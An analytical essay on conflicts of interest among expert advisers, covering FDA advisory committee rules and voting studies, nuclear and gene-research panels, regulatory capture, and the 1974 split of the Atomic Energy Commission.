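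If the sponsor has paid her in full for the completed consulting work, she has no current financial interest in it and Section 208 no longer applies. The appearance standard still applies because the contract ended within the past year. The FDA would probably be more willing to let her take part if she had advised on an unrelated drug for a small fee than if she had helped plan the trials the committee is about to discuss. If the work had ended 14 months ago, the FDA would normally disregard it, unless the relationship had been long and lucrative or had involved this drug.

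A panel member who owns $20,000 of shares in a rival of the applicant has a current interest, because approval could reduce the rival's sales. But she may keep the shares and vote, because the rival is not a party to the application and her holding is below the $25,000 exemption in the 2009 regulations.

With $30,000 of shares, she would need a waiver. In January 2025 the FDA granted a similar waiver to a member of its committee on pain drugs who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The agency said it needed the member's expertise and noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

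Whether the trial disqualifies her depends on the drug she is testing. If it is also for heart failure, she is the lead investigator on a competing product, and under the 2008 guidance the FDA would not consider a waiver. If it is a blood thinner that doesn't compete with the sponsor's drug, the committee's advice won't affect the trial, and she may take part.

The trial could therefore exclude her even if it brought her no personal income, while the $20,000 of shares could not. The difference is defensible, because a doctor testing a competing treatment has funding to protect and professional reasons to want it to succeed. The FDA also does not offset one tie against another. The shares might bias her against the new drug and the consulting work might bias her towards it, but nobody can measure whether the two cancel out.

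### Reactor and gene panels

Section 208 also covers independent agencies such as the NRC, so it applies to members of its reactor committee, the ACRS. A member with a conflict usually stays out of the affected review, and the committee's letters sometimes record that a named member took no part.

Reactor experts often come from the industry, so their past jobs commonly raise questions about conflicts of interest. The federal regulations give the example of an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from a waste company the agency regulates. The engineer's work won't affect the company's ability to pay, so the pension is not a financial conflict, though the engineer should still consider how it looks. By the same reasoning, a retired reactor designer could review a former employer's plant without breaking section 208 if the review did not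 put the designer's pension at risk.

Some members of the RAC, the gene-splicing committee at NIH, did the kind of research they were regulating. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the first committee, led the team that bred a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the committee had to consider whether the strain was safe enough for riskier experiments. Curtiss knew more about the strain than anyone else on the committee and had the most to gain from its approval.

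Recusal suits a case like that, because one person can answer questions and then leave the decision to the others. If a member's university had a financial stake in a particular trial, section 208 would also require the member to withdraw or get a waiver. Until 1989 the only individual waiver was for interests too small to matter. But recusal was little help when the RAC revised the safety guidelines for a whole field. Nearly every molecular biologist on the committee had to work under those guidelines, and without them the committee would have lost most of its knowledge of the subject. The non-scientists who joined from late 1978 were a better safeguard, because they had no experiments of their own that depended on looser rules.

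### Payments after the vote

Panel members can report a contract they hold, are negotiating or recently ended, but not one they haven't been offered yet. If a cardiologist votes for a drug in March and the sponsor hires her as a speaker in September, she has not broken any disclosure rule.

The journalist Charles Piller investigated such payments in "Hidden conflicts?" (*Science*, 2018). He traced 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that it approved between 2008 and 2014. Afterwards, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research money from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and 26 of those 40 received more than $100,000.

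These payments don't show that companies were rewarding votes. The FDA and drug companies both seek out leading specialists, so many of the same people would have received industry money even if they had never joined a panel. But members know which companies hire in their field, and the prospect of work may influence them even if no one promises anything. The FDA could ask members not to accept money from the sponsor or its close competitors for a year or two after a vote. Some specialists would then lose a good deal of research funding, and some would decline to serve.

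### Money paid to a member's organisation

Patient and consumer representatives rarely have direct ties to drug companies, but the organisations they lead often do. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied 234 voting meetings of 12 FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. They searched for groups that the representatives led or regularly took part in, then checked whether drug companies had donated to those groups in the year of the meeting.

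At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 10.7% of the meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review had given money to the representative's group. These ties were often not mentioned at the meeting. Even when a representative named the group, the public had no routine way to learn who its donors were.

The rates varied widely between committees. Consumer representatives with such ties attended 88.9% of the meetings on nervous system drugs. But only 39 people served as consumer representatives at 224 meetings, so one or two people who attended often could account for a committee's high rate. The overall figures are more likely too low than too high, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors whenever they couldn't find a list of its donors.

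The FDA's 2016 draft treats active involvement in a sponsor-funded organisation as an appearance issue. The agency may therefore have known about some of these ties and authorised the members to take part. But the section of Form 3410 on appearance issues takes up about 2% of the form, has the vague heading "Other Involvements" and doesn't ask for a list. A volunteer who chairs a patient charity could fill it in honestly without thinking to mention the charity's donors.

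Such donations may matter less than a consulting fee, since the representative may receive none of the money, but they can matter more when a charity depends on one company and could close if it withdrew. Kanter and Mankowitz cite earlier research in which 12% of patient advocacy organisations said that more than half their funding came from industry. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a systematic review that found four studies in which industry-funded patient groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. Companies prefer to fund groups that already agree with them, so the studies don't establish that the money changed anyone's position.

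### People outside the rules

Some speakers at FDA meetings do not have to follow the rules for members. Industry representatives are exempt because their job is to present the industry's point of view. In April 2025 the FDA said it would remove them from committees where the law allowed, but the law requires a drug industry representative on certain committees. Members of the public are encouraged, but not required, to disclose who paid for their travel. GAO found that speakers made disclosure statements in 109 of 137 presentations at 17 meetings of the opioid committees.

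The FDA can also seek advice outside its advisory committees. In 2025 it held five "expert panels", which officials say are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The FDA's conflict guidance covers only committees under that Act. RAPS reported that two scholars, Daval and Kesselheim, argued that a court might plausibly find the panels unlawful. If the FDA's view prevails, officials could avoid the committee rules on conflicts by calling a group an "expert panel".

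### Commitment to an idea

An *intellectual conflict of interest* is a stake in being right, and Form 3410 has no section for it. Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years arguing that a certain protein causes a disease, and a company asks the FDA to approve a drug that targets the protein. Approval would vindicate the scientist's career even if the scientist owns no shares in the company and has never worked for it.

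A published opinion could bias a panel member more than a small shareholding does, since members can sell their shares before a meeting but still have a reputation to protect. A rule disqualifying anyone who had published an opinion would, however, exclude the best-informed candidates first, because knowledgeable people usually have opinions. An official could also use the rule to exclude critics, as almost any expert has written something that could be treated as a commitment to one side.

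The existing rules cover a few cases with clearer evidence. The 2016 draft states the principle that members should not review their own work. If a member leads a charity that takes the sponsor's money, the FDA considers whether the charity has taken a position on the product. Past involvement in a lawsuit over the product can also raise an appearance issue. Federal regulations also allow the agency to remove a member for a "demonstrated bias" that interferes with objective advice. Officials can check authorship, public positions and lawsuits without guessing what someone believes. Members with strong opinions but no such record can still take part. Their colleagues may know where they stand, so including experts who disagree with them is probably a better remedy than exclusion.

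### The European rules

The European Medicines Agency, which advises the European Commission on whether to approve drugs, publishes its experts' declarations of interests. It distinguishes direct interests, such as shares and consulting fees, from indirect ones, such as research grants to an expert's employer. For many past ties, it looks back three years, while the FDA usually looks back one. The cardiologist's consulting contract would count for longer in Europe, and the public could read about it.

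European courts have also overturned decisions because of experts' ties. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal of Aplidin, a cancer drug, partly because one of the experts worked at a university hospital that the court treated as a pharmaceutical company. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that reasoning in 2023. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert with ties to rival products had taken part in its review. The European Medicines Agency then had to reconsider how it screened its expert groups.

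In both cases, the company whose drug had been refused brought the lawsuit. An expert tied to a competitor may have reason to oppose an applicant, though critics of conflicted panels usually worry about members who favour the applicant. A company can use the conflict rules to challenge an unfavourable decision even when the scientific case for refusing the drug is sound.

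## Did financial ties change how members voted?

The conflict rules are based on the assumption that money can change a vote. Researchers have tested this mainly on the FDA's drug panels, whose members vote individually and in public after an official reads out their financial ties. The reactor committee issues joint letters, so it has no comparable record.

In 2005, an FDA panel weighed the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. But reporters examined this meeting because it was contentious, and one case can't show what usually happens.

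### Studies of disclosed ties

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, also looked for a link between financial ties and votes at the 221 meetings it covered. Only 76 meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they couldn't reveal any difference between members with and without ties. After also dropping meetings where nobody had a tie, the researchers had 11 meetings to compare for ties to the drug's sponsor and 18 for ties to a competitor.

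The relative risk is the probability that a member with a tie voted for the drug, divided by the same probability for a member without one, so a value of 1 means no difference. For ties to a competitor it was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.28). For ties to the sponsor it was 0.74, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong tendency to vote against the sponsor's drug to a fairly strong tendency to vote for it.

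The researchers also simulated the votes of members with ties, setting each member's chance of voting yes to the share of members without ties who had voted yes at the same meeting. Members with competitor ties had actually cast 36 yes votes, compared with an average of 29.5 over 100,000 simulated runs, 95% of which fell between 23.5 and 34.5.

This result is odd if members vote for their own financial gain, because someone paid by a competitor should want the new drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened out members with the worst ties to sponsors, or that any industry tie might signal a friendly attitude to industry. The FDA instead argued that members tended to vote against their financial interests, and that this was evidence against the charge that money tainted the votes.

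The FDA's argument is a reason to doubt that members sold their votes, but it doesn't rule out a friendly attitude towards drug companies. If people who work with these companies come to see new drugs more favourably, a panel full of them would lean towards approval even if no member was trying to profit.

The FDA then hired a consultancy, the Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) obtained the original data from Public Citizen, largely reproduced its results and added later meetings on drugs, vaccines and other biological products, and medical devices. The extended study covered 172 meetings from 2001 to early 2008. Its estimates were in the same direction as before but closer to 1. The relative risk was 1.13 for competitor ties (interval 0.98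 to 1.29) and 0.85 for sponsor ties (0.66 to 1.10), so neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect. In the simulation, though, members with competitor ties again cast more yes votes than chance would explain, 95 compared with an expected 82.5.

Both teams also checked whether outcomes would have changed if members with financial ties had not voted. Lurie and colleagues could test this at 43 meetings and found no changes. Ackerley and colleagues found seven changes in 139 meetings, but six of them only created or broke a tied vote. The only outcome that would have fully reversed was in May 2007, when a vaccine committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, outweighed the risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. At least four of the nine yes votes must have come from members with financial ties, and those ties were to competitors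 of the vaccine's maker.

In Lurie's sample, removing members with financial ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings. That doesn't necessarily show bias, because removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin. A 13 to 0 vote becomes 11 to 0 without two members, whatever their motives were. When Ackerley and colleagues excluded unanimous votes, removing members with sponsor ties hurt the drug's margin at 19 meetings and helped it at 18. For competitor ties, the split was still uneven, at 35 to 19.

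### Members tied only to the sponsor

Many members work for several companies at once, and the first two studies counted a person with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors in both groups. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated the two groups. It covered 1,379 members of the FDA's drug panels, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

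She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no) between two groups. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if ties made no difference). For members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.48).

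Voting also varied with the type of tie. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had nearly five times the odds of a favourable vote (odds ratio 4.97, p = 0.005). The publisher's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, also linked favourable votes to owning shares, paid speaking and steering committee membership when these ties were to the sponsor alone. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds of favouring the sponsor than members with no ties.

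These estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of votes. Judging from the p values, the data are compatible with an odds ratio of roughly 1.04 to 2.1 for members tied only to the sponsor, and roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for members with ties to both sides. Pham-Kanter therefore has fair evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but much weaker evidence that exclusive and multiple ties differ, because the two ranges overlap heavily. For the advisory boards the range is about 1.6 to 15, so the effect could be modest or very large.

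The obvious explanation is loyalty, since a member with one corporate client depends on that client, while a member with six can risk annoying any of them. Ties to rival companies may also pull a member in opposite directions.

But members may have favored a drug before its maker paid them. A diabetes specialist who thinks a new class of drug is promising is more likely to be offered a seat on the maker's advisory board, and more likely to accept it. If she would have voted yes without the fee, recusing her would remove a supporter of the drug, but not one whose vote the fee had changed. The advisory-board result fits this explanation as well as it fits loyalty to the maker.

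A member who has advised the sponsor may also know the drug better than the rest of the panel, so some of the extra yes votes could be correct. The voting data can't separate these explanations, because they would all produce more yes votes from the same people. It would help to know whether a member's opinion of a drug changed after the payments began, or how the drugs performed once patients were taking them.

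Pham-Kanter concluded that regulators should treat different kinds of ties differently. She told Relias Media, a medical trade publisher, that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

### How a biased vote can leave the outcome unchanged

An odds ratio of about 1.5 can be consistent with studies in which removing members with ties changed almost nothing, as a worked example shows.

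An odds ratio of 1.5 can mean a substantial change in one member's behaviour. If she has a 50% chance of voting yes, her odds are 1 (0.5 / 0.5). The ratio raises her odds to 1.5, and her chance of voting yes to 60% (1.5 / 2.5).

If she sits on a panel of thirteen, close to the average of 12.4 members in the Eastern Research Group's data, she votes alongside twelve others. Each of them has a 50% chance of voting yes, and everyone votes independently. The panel favours the drug if at least seven members vote yes. If she had no bias, the chance of that would be exactly 50%.

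Her vote decides the result only when the other twelve members split six to six. That happens in 924 of the 4,096 possible combinations of their votes, or 22.6% of the time. The bias raises her chance of voting yes by 10 percentage points, so it raises the panel's chance of a favourable majority by 10% of 22.6%, or about 2.3 percentage points, from 50% to 52.3%.

If five members have the same bias, the calculation has to cover each number of yes votes they might cast between them.

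| Yes votes among the five | Chance | Needed from the other eight | Chance of at least that many | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 7 | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 6 | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 | 36.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 4 | 63.7% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 3 | 85.5% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 2 | 96.5% | 7.5% |

Adding the products shows that five biased members out of thirteen raise an even chance to 61.2%. Panels like that did exist, since more than half of the committee's members had disclosed a conflict at 22% of the meetings in Lurie's sample.

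However, a study would need a great many meetings to detect any effect from one biased member per panel. If each of the 43 meetings that Lurie and colleagues tested had been perfectly balanced and had one such member, the bias would have changed about one outcome. Most real votes are less balanced. If every other member has an 80% chance of voting yes, the same odds ratio raises the biased member's chance to about 86%, and the panel's chance of a favourable majority rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

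The relative risk of 1.1 in the 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues applies to an individual member's vote. They incorrectly wrote that it meant a 10% greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, that the meeting would favour the drug. In the example, raising one member's chance of voting for the drug from 50% to 55% raises the chance that an evenly divided panel of thirteen will favour it from 50% to 51.1%.

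Removing members with financial ties from the count is also a poor test of bias. It shows whether their votes were decisive, but an honest member can cast the deciding vote. The test also misses members' influence on one another. A respected specialist with a tie might persuade colleagues who have none, and removing the specialist's vote would leave those colleagues' votes in place.

### Comparing panels with the market and the FDA

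Joseph Golec, a finance professor, and James Cooper, a legal scholar, have been the main sceptics about the danger of financial ties. Golec, Cooper and Choi's *FDA Advisory Committees: An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (2013) covers 5,719 votes on 416 drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2012. Members with a conflict voted for approval 64.9% of the time, and members without one 62.3%. Their simplest statistical model gave an odds ratio of 1.12, which was not significant (p = 0.21) and barely changed when they controlled for each member's role and the drug under review.

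The largest gaps were among lay members. Consumer representatives with a conflict voted yes 69.0% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those without one. For patient representatives, the figures were 85.7% and 68.2%. Both gaps were only weakly significant and based on small numbers, since the two groups together made up 11% of the sample.

George Mason University's Searle Civil Justice Institute funded and published the report. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and spoke at a briefing on the report, noted in *FDA Panels* that the institute's money came from Daniel Searle, a former head of the drug company G.D. Searle. The other studies had interested backers too. Public Citizen campaigned for stricter rules, and the FDA paid for a study of its own panels. The studies' raw results still agree fairly well, though their interpretations differ more. The Eastern Research Group's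 analysis started from Public Citizen's data.

One of Golec's arguments is that members have little to gain. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, measured how share prices moved around panel meetings and found weak or insignificant effects. The median shareholding in the 2013 data was about $15,000, so even a 5% rise would earn its owner only $750. This is a reasonable argument about shares, but it has little bearing on a consultant who hopes the sponsor will hire her again, since the value of that relationship doesn't depend on the share price.

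Golec and Cooper later tried to judge whether panels with conflicted members gave worse advice, using two measures described in Gaffney's (2015) *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. The first was the stock market, on the theory that investors see nearly the same evidence as the panel and can predict a sensible vote. Panels with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approval votes that surprised investors. The second was the FDA's final decision. Panels with conflicts recommended approval 70.0% of the time, while the agency approved 75.2% of the same drugs, so these panels weren't more lenient than the agency.

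Neither the share price nor the FDA's decision is a yardstick independent of the panel. The FDA publishes waivers before a meeting, so investors who expect a conflicted panel to favour a drug can build that into the price, and a biased vote would then not surprise them. The FDA also hears the panel's advice before it decides. Gaffney adds that similar approval rates could hide disagreement about individual drugs. *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee Votes* (2015), from the newsletter Policy and Medicine, overstated the finding in its headline, because failing to detect an effect with weak tests does not show that there is none.

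A better measure is what happened to patients. The 2013 report describes political scientist Susan Moffitt's study of new drugs from 1986 to 2009. Drugs that went to a panel were less likely to have safety problems after approval, such as a new boxed warning. Among those drugs, however, the ones reviewed by a panel with conflicted members had more problems. This could mean that the advice was worse. It could also mean that the FDA granted waivers most readily for novel drugs, where few specialists were available and the risks were harder to foresee.

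### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Data | Ties counted | Result for yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 meetings, 2001–2004 | Those read out at the meeting | Competitor ties: relative risk 1.20. Sponsor ties: 0.74, very uncertain |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 meetings, 2001–2008 | Those read out, plus some FDA records | Competitor ties: 1.13. Sponsor ties: 0.85. Neither significant |
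| Golec, Cooper and Choi | 316 meetings, 1997–2012 | Only those that needed a waiver | Any tie: odds ratio 1.12, not significant |
| Pham-Kanter | 379 meetings, 1997–2011 | Reported ties, with exclusive ties kept separate | Sponsor only: odds ratio 1.49. Sponsor and competitors: 1.16, not significant |

Studies differ partly because they define financial ties differently. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, tried two measures on drug panels. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely to under a broader measure. The second result resembles Pham-Kanter's finding about honoraria from both sides, and it fits the idea that experts whom many companies want to hire tend to be more critical.

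Camara and Kyle also counted ties broadly but found the opposite relationship, with members who had ties more likely to vote for a drug. They looked for ties in members' scientific publications, in disclosures to the FDA and in the payment reports that companies must file under the Sunshine Act, according to the conference abstract *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016). So a broad measure doesn't by itself reverse the result, and it matters which extra ties it includes.

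All of the studies of disclosed conflicts share a selection problem. The FDA excludes people whose conflicts it considers most serious, so researchers are comparing members without ties to members whose ties an official has already judged tolerable. A small difference between those groups shows that members with tolerable ties behaved much like the others. It doesn't show how the excluded people would have voted, so it is weak evidence for abolishing the screening.

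Hidden ties probably make the estimates too small. The records rely on what members declare, so some people counted as having no ties will have had them. If ties encourage yes votes, those people raise the comparison group's approval rate and narrow the gap between the groups. They probably include patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take drug-company money, and members who received their first payment after the vote but were already hoping for it.

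New data won't resolve the dispute quickly, because waivers have become rare. In the 2013 report, at least one voting member had a conflict at 70% to 90% of meetings each year until 2008, when the share fell to 29%. By 2010 it was 3%. GAO found only one waiver and 15 recusals across 17 meetings of the opioid committees between 2018 and 2025. The FDA also let members with the appearance of a conflict take part seven times, but it didn't publish those authorisations, so outside researchers can't match them to votes.

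### Independence and expertise

Companies and the FDA seek out the same specialists. If the experts whom companies pay are better on average, a rule that removes them leaves panels with less expertise, and researchers who don't account for expertise may mistake good judgement for bias.

Conflict-of-interest rules can work as intended and still deprive a panel of the specialist it most needs. In 2005, a panel met to consider whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. It had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest.

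In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle tried to measure both the skill and the bias of members with industry ties. These members published more and won more NIH grants than members without ties. The researchers then built a model in which each member has a level of skill (how well she tells good drugs from bad) and a bias (how far she leans towards yes regardless of the evidence), and estimated both from the voting records. In these estimates, ties went with greater skill and a greater chance of a yes vote, but removing the ties had only a small effect on that chance. Skill and bias can't be observed directly, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how members decide.

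Cooper and Golec studied FDA panels after the 2007 law, when the agency largely stopped seating members with conflicts of interest. Average expertise on the panels dropped sharply and, to the researchers' surprise, members voted for approval more often. If the rule was meant to protect the public from lenient panels, it seems to have had the opposite effect. In an earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, expertise and links to advocacy groups explained votes better than financial ties did.

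The rise in yes votes is hard to credit to the loss of experts because the panels changed in other ways at about the same time. The same law required the FDA to send drugs with new active ingredients to a panel or explain why it hadn't, and the number of panel votes roughly doubled in 2008. Before then the agency could reserve panels for the cases it found difficult. If more of the drugs reaching panels were now straightforward, approval votes would have risen regardless of who the members were. In 2007 the FDA also began having members vote at the same moment instead of in turn.

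More yes votes don't necessarily mean that the newer panels gave worse advice. Someone would have to show that the additional approvals were mistakes.

Measuring expertise is also difficult. Researchers often judge it by publications and grants, but industry money helps scientists publish. The 2013 report cites a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said that industry involvement had contributed to their most important work. Excluding people with financial ties would therefore lower a panel's average publication count even if their replacements judged the evidence equally well. The muraglitazar panel better illustrates the real danger of exclusion, which is losing a whole specialty.

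The size of the trade-off also depends on how hard the agency looks for replacements. In an earlier study for the FDA, the Eastern Research Group found that members with more expertise were more likely to hold waivers, and that many comparable candidates would have needed waivers too or might not have been available. But the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth, which reaches people whom existing members already know, and GAO concluded in 2008 that the agency might have eased the shortage by searching more widely. Between 2001 and 2004, the share of members and voting consultants with conflicts ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, and it was 20% or less on seven of the 16 committees. Some fields may have fewer independent experts, but a gap that wide suggests that recruiting effort also mattered.

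McComas et al. (2005) surveyed FDA advisers for *Conflicted scientists*, and many appeared more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. These advisers know the harm a poorly informed discussion can do, but they are also the people whom stricter rules would exclude.

Other countries have avoided part of the choice by getting advice from specialists without giving them a vote. In the 2013 report's comparison of nine drug-review systems, Britain and Japan barred conflicted committee members from the evaluation, and both could consult outside experts whose names they kept from the public. But the public can't check the financial ties of unnamed experts, and a biased report from one of them could influence every member who reads it.

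## What happened when the body that promoted a technology also ran its panel?

Conflict-of-interest rules cover individual members' shares, fees and grants, but they barely address the agency that appoints the panel, sets its agenda and receives its advice. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required to promote nuclear power and also decided whether reactors were safe. NIH paid for much of the recombinant DNA research that its own committee, the RAC, oversaw. A member with no financial conflicts could still serve on a panel whose parent agency wanted a particular answer.

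### Capture without payment

Molecular biologists in the 1970s shared an outlook, though nobody had paid them to adopt it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a profession that largely regulated itself. Scientists awarded one another's grants through peer review and believed strongly in their right to govern their own work. Many had only basic training in handling dangerous microbes. They worked with viruses on open benches and pipetted cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug as the only barrier. They generally assumed that laboratory work was unlikely to upset the balance between people and microbes, and a panel of such scientists might never have thought to question that assumption.

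They also had career reasons to want the research to go ahead. In *Dealing With Experts*, an essay for the radical magazine *Science for the People*, Park and Thacher (1977) objected that most members of the NIH panel that wrote the first guidelines already used the technique or planned to. They quoted one member, Sidney Udenfriend, who feared that if outsiders could question this research, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

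But the first alarm also came from inside the field. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called Paul Berg with concerns about Berg's plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and dropped the experiment. Shared training can hide a risk from a whole panel, but it also lets members recognise risks. An outsider would probably not have known about the plan, let alone seen the danger.

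An agency that promotes a technology has another reason to favor approval, because its leaders answer to Congress for the technology's success. A delay counts against them even when it is prudent. A separate regulator also hears complaints about delay, but it has not promised to deliver a working reactor or a cure.

### A test for capture

Critics often call an agency captured simply because its decisions please the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

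- describe the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Describing the public interest is the hardest of these tasks. Engstrom (2013) points out that every claim of capture depends on such a description and on a guess about what an uncaptured agency would have done. Carpenter has suggested, in ProMarket, using the laws Congress has passed as the measure of the public interest. That avoids some arguments about values, but it works badly when the law gives an agency two aims.

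The requirement of deliberate action rules out much familiar evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to see things the railways' way as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

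Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to *cultural capture*, in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary. A shift in outlook counts only if it harmed the public and firms set out to produce it. They accept that this will miss some real cases. Other scholars would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what the industry proposes. That would catch more cases, but it would also count agencies that agreed with an industry because it was right. A panel's views can move towards those of the people it reviews without anyone having planned it, which is capture in the looser sense but not in the sense Carpenter and Moss would use.

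They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new agency. A weakly captured panel is therefore worth repairing.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial reactors possible and required the AEC both to encourage them and to regulate their safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it would slow the industry's growth.

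Regulation was the smallest of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) tasks. In *Containing the Atom*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored but did not control, Walker (1992) found that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promoting nuclear power. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors had about 135,000, many of them at weapons plants and national laboratories. The five commissioners who headed the AEC also made the final decisions on reactor licences.

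Congressional oversight did little to counter the conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, handled all atomic energy legislation and was the AEC's only oversight committee. Congress usually passed what the committee recommended. The AEC needed the committee's goodwill, and many of the committee's leading members were enthusiastic about nuclear power.

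The AEC recognised the problem early. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a director who no longer reported to the general manager in charge of development, and in 1963 it moved the regulatory and development staffs to different sites. These changes protected safety engineers from bosses whose job was to build reactors, but the same five commissioners remained responsible for both regulation and development. In 1956 the commission had allowed construction of the Fermi reactor against the advice of its safety panel, which showed that it could put development first.

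Until 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) division that developed new reactors also managed most of the agency's research on reactor safety. Small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970 suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC issued interim standards in 1971 and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in January 1972, scientists from the agency's own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards were strict enough. Their doubts led the AEC to tighten the standards at the end of 1973. The doubts became public largely because critics of nuclear power had forced a long hearing, where the critics could question the agency's experts.

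In 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington found a clearer failure in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A new law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC had told its licensing boards that they need not consider those effects unless someone at the hearing raised them. The court held that this fell short of the law.

The 1954 Act is a poor measure of the public interest for applying Carpenter and Moss's test to the AEC, because favouring growth was half of what the Act told the agency to do. The environmental law is a better measure, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling is good evidence that the AEC departed from it in a direction that suited the utilities. It is harder to show that the industry caused this departure. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had a motive to want lenient rules, but a motive isn't enough, and the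 AEC had its own reasons to be lenient. After years of trying to create a nuclear industry, it already wanted that industry to survive.

On this evidence, the AEC's duties plainly conflicted, but capture in the strict sense remains unproven. Any capture would have been weak at most, since the public was surely safer with the AEC's licensing system than with none. A rule against owning utility shares would not have helped, because the bias came from the agency's mission.

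### Why Congress split the agency

By the early 1970s, critics were attacking the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters had reason to want this because a licence from an agency that also promoted the industry did little to reassure worried people living near plants. The AEC itself asked for the separation in 1973.

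The AEC's conflict of interest was only part of the reason Congress split the agency when it did. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations put energy supply first. President Nixon had proposed a single energy research agency in June 1973, and in November, as fuel shortages worsened, he asked Congress to consider it separately from his other plans so that it could pass quickly. The committee wanted the country to be capable of energy self-sufficiency as early as 1984. Most of the AEC's staff and laboratories would go to the research agency, so the regulators had to be placed elsewhere. The committee called separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose" and described it as a response to growing criticism.

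It is unclear whether criticism alone would have led Congress to break up the agency. The complaint was well over a decade old when Congress acted in 1974, and by then an energy crisis had given it a second reason to do so.

President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the development work, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. The NRC took over licensing, along with the safety panel and the licensing boards.

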